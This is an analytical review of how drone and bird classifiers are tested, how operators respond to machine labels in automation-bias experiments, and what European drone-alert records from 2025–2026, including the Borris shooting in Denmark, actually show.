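Some earlier work used real flights. In 2020, NATO recorded drones at a test centre in the Netherlands with two radars and two radio direction finders. In *URANUS*, Lofù, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on these data and reported 90 per cent accuracy. NATO's test files had no labels, so the researchers used only the training files, which cover seven scenarios and four drone models. Only one scenario includes the fixed-wing drone, so holding that scenario out for testing would leave no fixed-wing examples for training. Researchers therefore cannot use these files to test whether a classifier recognises a fixed-wing drone in a new scenario.

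A classifier's accuracy also leaves out objects the system never detects. BirdRecorder's classifier was right on 98.2 per cent of its test images. In autumn 2022, ornithologists tracked red kites with laser range finders to check an earlier version of the whole system. It detected 85 per cent of the birds' tracks within 350 metres, but only half of those between 351 and 700 metres. It correctly classified 98 per cent of the kites it tracked. If that rate also held at the longer distances, the system failed to label about half of the kites there correctly, almost entirely because it had not detected them. The developers expected their newer detection software to do better.

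Combining sensors does not remove false alarms either. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* (2024) used three recordings to test a system that combines radar with ordinary and thermal cameras. Of the objects the system labelled as drones, 82 per cent were drones, and the rest included birds and aeroplanes. That share would be lower where drones are rarer.

*Object Identification Under Known Dynamics* (2025) reports that its classifier, which classifies drones by their motion, was 96 per cent accurate on 300 unseen trajectories. The classifier had some difficulty telling quadcopters from helicopters.

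The table compares five of the tests. The accuracy figures cannot rank the systems, because the tasks and the mixes of objects differ.

| Study | Data | Mix of objects | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutia and colleagues | 4,000 simulated flights | Eight types, 500 flights each | 20% of flights | 88% accuracy, counting shared labels as correct |
| Shulman, *EchoHawk* | 19,275 one-second sound clips | 13% drones | Whole recordings held out in turn | 97% accuracy; 94% of drone clips found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
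| *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* | About 680,000 labelled images | Kites, other birds, aircraft and other objects, 25% each in the test | More than 100,000 images | 98.2% accuracy; about 2% of non-birds labelled as birds |
| Lofù and colleagues | NATO flights from 2020 | Four drone models | Drawn from the same seven scenarios | 90% accuracy |
| *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* | Radar and camera recordings | Drones and other flying objects | Three recordings | 82% precision |

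### The same recording in training and test

A dataset with thousands of examples may contain only a few independent recordings. Researchers often cut one long recording into short clips, which share the same background noise, equipment and individual drone. If some of these clips go into training and others into the test, a classifier can do well by recognising the recording instead of the drone. This is a form of *data leakage*, in which the training data includes information about the test that would not be available in use.

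Shulman measured the effect in the EchoHawk study of drone sounds. The study's 2,420 drone clips come from 1,332 files, which in turn come from only 257 continuous recordings. Shulman first divided the data by file, so two files from the same recording could end up on opposite sides of the split. He then kept each recording entirely on one side and grouped the harmless sounds by speaker or original clip.

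At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detection rate of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 93.7 to 87.5 per cent, so its misses doubled. A neural network's detection rate fell from 97.9 to 96.8 per cent, a change smaller than the uncertainty in the result. Leakage therefore inflated these scores only modestly. Dividing the data by file had already prevented some leakage, and a completely random division of clips might have inflated the scores more.

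The harmless sounds in EchoHawk are probably a bigger problem. They are everyday noises and short recordings of speech, which are easier to distinguish from a drone than trucks or generators are. The random forest's accuracy was 95 per cent on the real recordings, but 86 per cent on simulated sounds that included ground vehicles and heavy noise.

Leakage had a much larger effect on radio data. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell apart two drone models in DroneRF, a public dataset. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.74 when clips from the same recordings appeared in both the training and test data. The score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give, when whole recordings were held out for testing.

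There were only four recordings of each drone model, so the exact score is not very informative. But a buyer who saw only the higher score would have had no warning that the classifier could fail completely on a new flight. The score for detecting whether any drone was present barely changed, but DroneRF cannot reliably test detection because it has only one recording without a drone, and clips from that recording were in both the training and test sets each time.

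Shulman explains the problem with a theorem about separating points. If p numbers describe each recording and there are at most p recordings, a flat boundary can almost always separate the recordings according to any set of labels. A classifier can then memorise the labels without learning anything about drones.

Shulman illustrated this with a simulation of eight recordings for each of two classes, describing each clip with 20 numbers, only one of which depended on the class. The best possible accuracy on a new recording was about 65 per cent. When the recordings had strongly distinctive backgrounds, dividing the clips at random gave an accuracy of 100 per cent, while holding out whole recordings gave 50 per cent. Even with 32 recordings per class and somewhat less distinctive backgrounds, dividing the clips at random gave 97 per cent.

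Holding out whole recordings gives a more accurate estimate of a classifier's performance but does not improve the classifier. For that, developers need more independent recordings, preferably from several sites and seasons. They also need to test the classifier at a new site to find out whether it relies on the local background.

### Objects outside the known classes

A classifier that knows only quadcopters, fixed-wing drones and birds must give a balloon one of those three labels. Many researchers therefore add an "unknown" output. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes one method for radio signals. The program represents each signal as a point and measures its distance from the centre of each known class, taking into account how widely that class spreads. It rejects a signal whose distance from the nearest class exceeds

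average distance within the class + 3 standard deviations

If the distances follow a bell curve, this limit accepts more than 99 per cent of the signals from known drones. Unfamiliar signals may lie just as close to a known class, so the program may not reject them. The method also labels every signal it rejects an "unknown UAV", so it could label something other than a drone as a drone.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan tested whether a program could notice drones that were missing from its training data. In simulation, their classifier learned to recognise two quadcopters, a fixed-wing drone and birds, and labelled these with 91 per cent accuracy. They then added a racing drone and a six-rotor drone, and measured how often a randomly chosen object of a new type scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen object of a known type. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and their method gave 56. In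 another test, with the racing drone as the only new type, it gave about 25 per cent, so the method usually rated the racing drone as more familiar than the known objects.

The paper instead emphasises that the program's internal features separated the two new drones from each other almost perfectly. That could help engineers sort objects that someone has already flagged as unknown, but it would not help a crew whose system confidently labels a new drone as a familiar type. The paper attributes some of the low scores to a tight boundary around the known classes. This explanation is unconvincing because the measure compares scores across all possible boundaries.

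Large language models that accept images do not need a fixed list of classes, but they can misidentify what they are shown. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested them in a simulated game in which four defenders protect an area from intruders. In the part that used images, four intruders shared the airspace with a bird and two civilian drones. The models received the position, velocity and a reference picture of each object, and influenced which objects the defenders pursued.

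The stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, played in two set-ups. In one, each defender's model adjusted its bids for targets in an auction, and in the other, a single commander assigned all the defenders. With ordinary pictures, the models dropped intruders from pursuit in 1 per cent of answers in the auction and 16 per cent of decisions under the commander. When the researchers gave the intruders pictures that resembled birds and changed nothing else, the figures rose to 59 and 61 per cent. The intruders often flew faster than any bird in the game could, but the models still dropped many of them.

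The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions: "Some red intruders may be disguised as birds." This reduced the figures to 0 and 25 per cent. The defenders destroyed 14 of 20 intruders in each set-up, up from 4 in the auction and 2 under the commander. The added sentence did not fix the problem for a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which as commander still left disguised intruders without a pursuer in 42 per cent of its decisions.

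These results come from only five runs per set-up, and a decision not to pursue only indirectly shows how a track was labelled, since a commander may have no defender to spare. The warning also named the exact deception, which an operator could not do without knowing what disguise to expect. It could also send defenders after real birds.

### From the test set to a working site

Balanced test sets are useful for comparing classes, but they do not reflect the mix of objects in the sky. Half of BirdRecorder's test images show birds, while most objects near an airport might be birds on one day and vehicles on another. The harmless objects also vary by site. The developers worked near an airfield, and including pictures of paragliders significantly increased false alarms. They had not yet run long-term tests in fog and heavy rain.

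Testers also need to know what each object really was. Ornithologists labelled BirdRecorder's images, and the developers then used the model to find suspicious labels for the ornithologists to recheck. This corrects many mistakes but is less likely to find an image that the model and the ornithologists both got wrong in the same way, so the test may slightly overstate the model's accuracy.

Checking whether a detection is correct is harder outdoors. *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification in Low SNR Environments* (2024) describes a field test of a radio detector beside a lake 2.3 kilometres wide. The detector produced apparent false alarms in the direction of the lake, but the researchers could not rule out a real drone on the far side.

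*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) describes an attempt to make field trials comparable. COURAGEOUS, a project funded by the European Union, developed ten standard scenarios and held trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain. The test drones carried GPS loggers, and police units flew some routes freely to make the movements less predictable. The project published its method but withheld the systems' performance data as security-sensitive.

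It measures false alarms by the total duration of tracks that a system labels as drones but that match no test drone. A hundred false tracks of ten seconds each therefore count the same as one track of 1,000 seconds, although the hundred would interrupt a crew far more often. A stranger's drone passing through the trial would also count as a false alarm.

Field trials that publish the number of false alarms per day are hard to find, and the number can be estimated only roughly from a laboratory false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, a program that judged each second of sound separately would raise 36 false alarms an hour, or 864 a day, with no drone nearby. A working system could require several detections in a row before raising an alarm, which would reduce the number, but not by much if a passing truck triggered the program every second until it was out of earshot.

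The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative than accuracy alone. EchoHawk's random forest and neural network differed by less than two percentage points in accuracy, but by more than twenty points in the share of drone clips they found at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

Calibration has to be tested separately, for example by collecting many tracks that scored about 90 per cent and checking whether about 90 per cent of their labels were right. BirdRecorder's developers report 99 per cent accuracy after three or four seconds of tracking, but this figure appears to come from the program's own probabilities on example flights. Those probabilities match its actual accuracy only if the program is well calibrated. The program combines successive images, which can share an error just as two sensors can, so its confidence could rise while the label stayed wrong. Bhutia and colleagues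 also combine successive seconds of one flight and treat the resulting rise in belief as greater confidence, which carries the same risk.

Calibration tests also need many objects of known identity. With 100 tracks that the classifier scored at about 90 per cent, chance alone could move the measured share of correct labels by about six percentage points either way. An airport could quickly collect 100 bird tracks but might wait years for 100 hostile drones. Testers would therefore have to use staged flights, and an attacker may not fly the way they do.

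## Experiments on operators who receive a machine's label

The tests described so far measured classifiers working alone. In most air-defence units, a person sees the label and decides what to do. That person may correct the classifier's mistake, accept it, or reject a correct label. Researchers have studied this choice with pilots, cadets, radiologists and paid online participants, but seldom with serving air-defence operators.

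### Commission, omission and aversion

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. It can cause *errors of commission*, in which a person acts on a wrong output, for example by treating an airliner as hostile because the screen labels it hostile. It can also cause *errors of omission*, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, even though other evidence showed that action was needed. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

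The idea of automation bias comes largely from cockpit research. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulator experiment in which pilots faced an engine fire and an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Since some pilots made the mistake without automation, an accident that follows bad automated advice may not have been caused by it. In a 1998 study, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

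Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think people save effort by accepting the machine's output instead of searching for evidence, and others think people trust the machine more than its record justifies. Both explanations apply only if contrary evidence was available to the operator. An operator who sees only a "hostile" symbol, with no sign that the track broke a minute earlier, has nothing to check it against. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. These distinctions matter in practice because telling operators to be more sceptical would not help those who lack evidence or have too much work.

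### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied errors of commission with a task that resembles aircraft identification. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger, had some university education, and had taken part in an earlier survey in nine countries.

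Participants had to identify aircraft by comparing the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. The first five of these pictures hid the features only partly. The last five were harder, and some hid one feature completely.

After each answer, a supposed team member gave advice, and the participant could keep the answer or switch. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task (high confidence) or was "still undergoing testing" (low confidence). The advice was either right or wrong. These three variables gave eight conditions. In a ninth, the team could not be reached and the first answer stood.

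The paper gives two sets of switching rates without reconciling them. The rates are 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public in its summary statistics, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its comparison of conditions. In both sets, cadets switched about 60 per cent as often as the public. The table uses the second set.

| Adviser | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
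| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| High confidence | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Low confidence | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made little difference. Among the public, neither the adviser's testing status nor whether it was human affected how often people changed their answers.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the guide. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These figures are adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. The 95 per cent interval for the cadets is wide, at about 4 to 12 per cent, but it does not overlap with the public's interval of 15 to 21 per cent.

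Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of the easier rounds and followed wrong advice in 4 per cent. The figures for the public were 45 and 9 per cent.

The aversion figures are probably much too high. The paper describes them as shares of the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Advice that is right half the time should contradict the first answer in about half of all rounds, whatever the participant's skill. The cadets had 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so they should have received advice in about 524 rounds and been contradicted in about 260. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, received advice that agreed, and kept the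 answer. The public's total shows the same pattern. The comparison between cadets and the public on wrong advice is less affected, but these counts give little support to the claim that aversion greatly outweighs bias.

The researchers think the cadets were less biased because training had taught them to trust a system only as far as its testing justified, though they acknowledge that their experiment cannot establish the cause. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI, and the cadets knew more about AI than the public did. They were also more enthusiastic about its benefits, yet more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Among the public, the share who agreed was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed.

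A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a well-tested adviser. The statistical adjustment for practice scores partly accounts for this difference in skill, but five rounds are a crude measure. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people became familiar with AI in between.

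The cadets responded sensibly, given what they knew, to being told how much an adviser had been tested, but this could not make them more accurate because the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. A crew that worked with such a system for months might notice how often it was wrong.

### What people know about AI and about themselves

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to a public sample of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time.

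Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI applications. According to their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answers on AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

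This curve measures reliance, not error, because a switch could correct a mistake or create one. In a separate analysis of people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. So those who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to rely on it. Very few people were at the top of the knowledge scale, though, with only 25 answering both quiz questions fully correctly. The model also explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in switching, so an air force could not use a quiz like this to pick reliable operators.

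Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. The best performers also paid more attention to whether the AI was described as tested, switching about 20 per cent of the time for a tested system and 16 per cent for an untested one. People who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to the stated testing. Certifying that a classifier has passed its trials may therefore do little to persuade the operators who most doubt it.

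A statement about testing applies to every label a system gives. Ahmad and colleagues wanted classifiers to provide a confidence score for each track instead. In an experiment with such scores, people relied less on low-confidence advice. They rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and their overall performance did not improve. They also took longer and reported a heavier workload.

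### Experts who give the machine too little weight

Radiologists are a useful comparison because they judge ambiguous images for a living. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their average performance. Their average performance did improve when they were given the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

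The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's, so they had not ignored it. Assistance helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, and wrongly treated its estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just examined.

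A person can easily make both mistakes at once. The earlier classifier's alert should multiply the odds that a track is hostile by 49 if it is independent of everything else the operator knows. A cautious operator might multiply them by only 7. But if the operator has already studied the radar echo the classifier used, the alert may add very little, and the correct factor may be only 2. The operator would then have undervalued the classifier and still moved too far towards "hostile".

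In the paper's model, underweighting alone never makes assistance harmful, and the harm comes from counting shared evidence twice. This is a serious concern for air defence, where the operator and the classifier often work from the same radar. The researchers propose giving most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That is hard to transfer to a missile battery, because a classifier working alone would decide which aircraft to shoot at.

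The measured benefit of a machine's label also depends on who decides the right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) recorded people's decisions about medical images before and after they saw an AI's output. By the dataset's original labels, the AI turned 184 wrong decisions into right ones and 59 right decisions into wrong ones. Independent radiologists then supplied new labels, and on the 27 images they considered unambiguous, the figures were 61 and 40. The AI still helped, but the ratio of corrections to new mistakes fell from about 3:1 to 3:2. An air-defence unit would find such a check difficult because it often never learns what an object was.

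### Does expertise protect against bias?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for reasons why experiments on automation bias have had different results. By their count, nine studies found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing a task from their own work. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found some bias, but the evidence was much weaker. The review's lists of studies do not quite match its totals, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

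Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in experiments comes from participants who have no reason to check the advice. If so, which is plausible, survey results would exaggerate the problem for professional crews. But the review compares studies that used different tasks, so expertise was not the only thing that varied. Other evidence counts against their explanation. The experienced pilots in the 1998 study missed more. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow the suggestions.

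Expertise may also raise confidence more than accuracy. When researchers asked novice and expert air traffic operators to pick out threatening targets from uncertain sensor data, the experts were significantly more confident but not significantly faster or more accurate. If confident operators are slower to accept correction, as the nine-country results suggest, experience could make a crew more resistant to a machine's labels, whether right or wrong.

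### The effort of disagreeing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a large experiment as its main example of automation bias. The report says people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Both statements are accurate, but the experiment's full results are less alarming.

In the original study, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online participants ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", which the researchers had written themselves. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

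Participants who had to type a value rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. This advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The extra effort therefore changed which mistakes people made more than how many. That would still matter a great deal for an air-defence crew. If an operator can accept a "hostile" label with one key but must type a reason to change it, more wrong labels will probably stand, and correct decisions about other aircraft do not make up for shooting down an airliner.

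Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, but the design rewarded scepticism. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so rejecting every figure would have scored 57 per cent and accepting every figure 43 per cent. Whether scepticism helps in air defence depends on the label. In the earlier example, only about 5 per cent of threat alerts were real, so an operator would be right to doubt them. Nearly all the "harmless" labels were right, and an operator who doubted those as much would have to check thousands of birds.

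Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect on people's behaviour, and neither did making the first three figures all correct or all wrong. Three errors in a row left later decisions almost unchanged, whereas earlier research on algorithm aversion had found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err.

Participants caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82 per cent of the figures with a misspelt number and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31 per cent when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. Likewise, an operator can easily see that the label "bird" is wrong for a track moving at 200 metres a second, but needs to know a good deal about radar to suspect that a track labelled "drone" is a roof fan.

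### From a survey to a crew

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That claim may be too strong, since Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) had already tested 12 expert radar-image analysts from the Israeli Air Force with an automatic target-recognition system. The analysts searched still images that each contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets. *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) used a task closer to air-defence work, in which expert operators had a few minutes to identify an object from uncertain sensor data. But it tested a way of displaying uncertainty rather than people's response to a classifier's label.

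None of these experiments reproduces the rarity of real attacks. If one aircraft in a thousand had been hostile, the 236 cadets would have seen two or three hostile aircraft among all 2,360 pictures, too few to measure how often anyone missed one. The West Point design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. For a crew that watches thousands of harmless tracks between attacks, omission may well be the more common error. A better classifier could make omissions more frequent, since Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

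Time pressure has received somewhat more attention. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so haste may not be the reason. Studies of warship teams under time pressure have recorded mistakes that a one-person survey could not produce. Team members confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attached one track's history to another. Mix-ups between tracks could lead a team to apply a correct label to the wrong aircraft.

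The exact percentages do not apply to combat. If the crew at the site with 200 false alerts a month accepted wrong threat labels as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, it would accept about 17 of them. Accepting a label does not mean firing, since a crew can query the aircraft again, call another unit or wait. The cadets had only one picture, one piece of advice and a few seconds to decide.

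It is also unclear whether danger and fatigue would make a crew more or less likely to accept a machine's label. A tired operator might accept labels to save effort, while a frightened one might see an attack that the machine has not detected. Researchers cite accidents involving both too much trust in a machine and too little. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 to automation bias, while Kahn and colleagues say the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected correct information from its system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

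The experiments are better evidence about what influences people than about how often crews will err. Participants responded to the system's reputation, the effort of overruling it and doubts about their own skill even in a short task with nothing at stake, so it is reasonable to expect real operators to do the same. However, survey participants decide alone, whereas an operator works within a chain of command and may have orders to treat the system's label as correct unless a superior says otherwise. Kahn and colleagues point out that such procedures could lead a unit to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual operator is biased.

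## What records of drone and balloon alerts show

Records of real alerts are the best guide to how often an alarm turns out to be a threat, because nobody controls the mix of objects in the sky outside the laboratory. Analysts who know what caused each alarm can estimate precision, the share of alarms caused by threats. They can't calculate the false-alarm rate, because nobody recorded the harmless objects that caused no alarm. The records also omit threats that nobody noticed, so they show only part of the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. Many public records begin with a person who saw a light in the sky rather than with a classifier, which makes them better evidence about base rates and official reactions than about software.

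### Sixty incidents in Europe

The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 reported drone incidents in 11 European countries between August and November 2025. Four involved confirmed Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia*. For 40 others, Trouw found no image, radar data or debris confirming a drone. It attributed at least 14 incidents to ordinary causes such as aircraft, helicopters, ships and stars.

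The "ordinary" group probably includes three real drones whose owners meant no harm, because Trouw's map shows three hobby or tourist drones and 11 objects that were not drones, which add up to the group's total of 14. On that reading, seven of the 18 explained incidents (39 per cent) involved a drone, and four (22 per cent) involved a Russian one. The three main groups add up to 58, so the overall figure of "about 60" may simply be rounded.

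Neither percentage is a good estimate for all 60 incidents. The share involving Russian drones could be anywhere from 7 per cent, if only the confirmed cases did, to 77 per cent, if every unexplained case did too. The explained cases are not a random sample, because a crashed drone leaves wreckage and an astronomer can check a star's position, while a small drone that flies home leaves nothing to examine. The headline's "not linked to Russia" is therefore accurate only in the sense that nobody has established a link.

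Trouw blamed the many false alarms partly on reliance on human observers and partly on public and media attention during a tense period. Patrick Bolder, a Dutch defence analyst, told DutchNews.nl (2025) that only a few radars in the Netherlands could distinguish drones from aircraft or birds.

Even official confirmation can be hard to assess. In November 2025 the Dutch air force fired ground-based weapons at drones reported over Volkel Air Base. The defence ministry said that the drones left and that nobody recovered them (Associated Press, *Dutch military opens fire at drones over Volkel Air Base*, 2025). On another occasion, two F-35 fighters took off to check an unknown object, which the ministry said was a drone that had no transponder signal and posed no direct threat (Ukrinform, *Dutch fighter jets scramble after reports about a drone*). The ministry's statement is stronger evidence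 than a passer-by's report, but it doesn't establish who flew the drone or why.

Belgium opened several criminal investigations after 17 unexplained sightings over nuclear plants, military sites and airports, according to *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response* (Rostampour, 2025). A spokesperson for the federal prosecutors said cases move from local to federal level when there are signs of espionage or foreign interference.

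### Denmark's two weeks of alarms

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for about four hours after people reported drones in its airspace. The next day, police said a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones there (Associated Press, *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours*, 2025). Officials had decided not to shoot because the airport was full of passengers. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident the most serious attack yet on Denmark's critical infrastructure (Burke and Silk, *Denmark PM*, 2025).

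Nine months later, the police closed the case without a suspect. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) reported in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* that the police could neither confirm nor rule out drones. The police also regretted their earlier wording, Poulsen (2026) reported in *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn*. By then, the confident first description had long since shaped the public response.

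More alarms followed at other airports and at military bases. On 27 September, Defence Command Denmark (Forsvarskommandoen) announced in *Regarding drones over Denmark* that the armed forces could "confirm" drones at several of their sites. The command's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026) is the public summary of a restricted evaluation of the episode. Military units sent in just under 200 reports of something in the air between 22 September and 6 October, or about 13 a day. The command concluded that some were very probably not drones, and that one might have been a glider. It also concluded that there had been drones "in several cases", based on soldiers' observations and technical information. The summary gives no exact number, so nobody can use it to calculate the precision of the reports.

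According to the evaluation, the reports are hard to interpret because the military did not know how much drone activity was normal over its bases, so it could not tell how unusual those two weeks were. The military had also posted extra soldiers to watch the sky, and reports rose over the same period. If each lookout post reported one unexplained light every two nights, going from 10 posts to 50 would raise the nightly total from 5 to 25 with no increase in the number of objects.

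The wording of the reports made things worse because at first every report went up the chain under the heading "drone incident", even when nobody had validated the sighting. On 29 September the command changed the heading to "report of air observation", and the next day it began using a new method to assess how likely each object was to be a drone. By then, headquarters had received a week of reports under the old heading. A classifier creates the same problem when it passes on the label "drone" without its score.

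Some reports were based on more than a light seen in the dark. On 25 September the crew of a military vessel reported that four drones had surrounded it, and the crew had seen drones both by eye and with thermal equipment. The next day, soldiers at an air base observed drones, confirmed the sightings with thermal equipment and tried to jam the drones, with no visible effect. The failed jamming does not establish what the objects were, because a jammer might have no effect on a drone flying a stored route and would have none on an airliner or a star.

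The police were more cautious than the military. The broadcaster TV 2 asked all 12 police districts about their investigations, and eight had reached a conclusion. None of the eight could establish that there had been illegal drones, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026), a Danish newspaper article. One district used radar and phone data, video and witness statements but could neither confirm nor dismiss the reports. The two findings are compatible because the police were looking for proof of an offence, while the military was judging what its soldiers had probably seen. The military's evaluation did not draw on the police investigations.

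*Talepapir* (2025), the government's speaking notes for a parliamentary hearing on 8 October, distinguishes between seeing something in the air and being certain that it is a drone. According to the notes, some daily sightings are undoubtedly drones, but people also mistake small planes and the light from wind-turbine blades for them.

### Forty-three shots at Borris

The most serious Danish incident took place at Borris, a military camp and firing range in western Jutland where a guard unit was protecting Ukrainian trainees. On the night before 24 September, soldiers there reported a drone shining a light on a building from 30 metres above the ground. The following night they fired nine shots at several more drones and hit nothing, according to *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026), and on the evening of 28 September they fired 43 shots.

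According to the June 2026 evaluation, someone at the camp noticed a flying object at about 20:05, and a check on a flight-tracking service indicated a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres. At 20:15 people in several parts of the camp saw an object that witnesses put at 150 to 200 metres. At about 20:20, after it had passed over the camp, soldiers fired rifles at it on the duty officer's orders. The sky was clear, and the shooters were experienced and had watched the object for about five minutes. Air-traffic data showed no relevant flights at 20:20, so the command judged it unlikely that the soldiers had fired at a crewed aircraft by mistake.

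sUAS News' *'They just shot at a plane'* (2026) summarises evidence found by TV 2 that the time was wrong. A resident sent a message at 20:09 that read, "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp". Flight data showed a Widerøe passenger plane over the camp between 20:06 and 20:07.

On 1 October 2026 the army corrected its account. Its chief, Major General Peter Boysen, said the soldiers had fired between 20:06 and 20:08, while the airliner was passing. The army still denied that they had fired at it. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) reports that the new times are based on a video from 20:06, which the army believes was just before the shooting, and a phone call at 20:07:57, which it believes was just after. The army command had reached the same times before an official account in November 2025 gave 20:20 instead. The new report does not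 explain why.

The correction removes the best argument in the June evaluation. The check for other aircraft was sound but covered the wrong minute. The ten-minute gap between the airliner and the supposed drone is also hard to maintain. If someone first noticed an object at 20:05, at most three minutes passed before the last shot, which is too short for five minutes of observation after the flight check.

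The army also says that the ammunition could reach a height of about 1,900 metres and that the plane came no closer than about 2,700 metres to the shooters. B.T. gives the plane's height as 2,100 metres instead of 2,800, but that is also out of reach. These figures are good evidence that the passengers were not in danger, but they don't show what the soldiers were aiming at. The soldiers' account is more relevant to that question. They insist that they fired in a completely different direction and are certain that they shot at drones. Boysen assessed the targets as "probably" drones.

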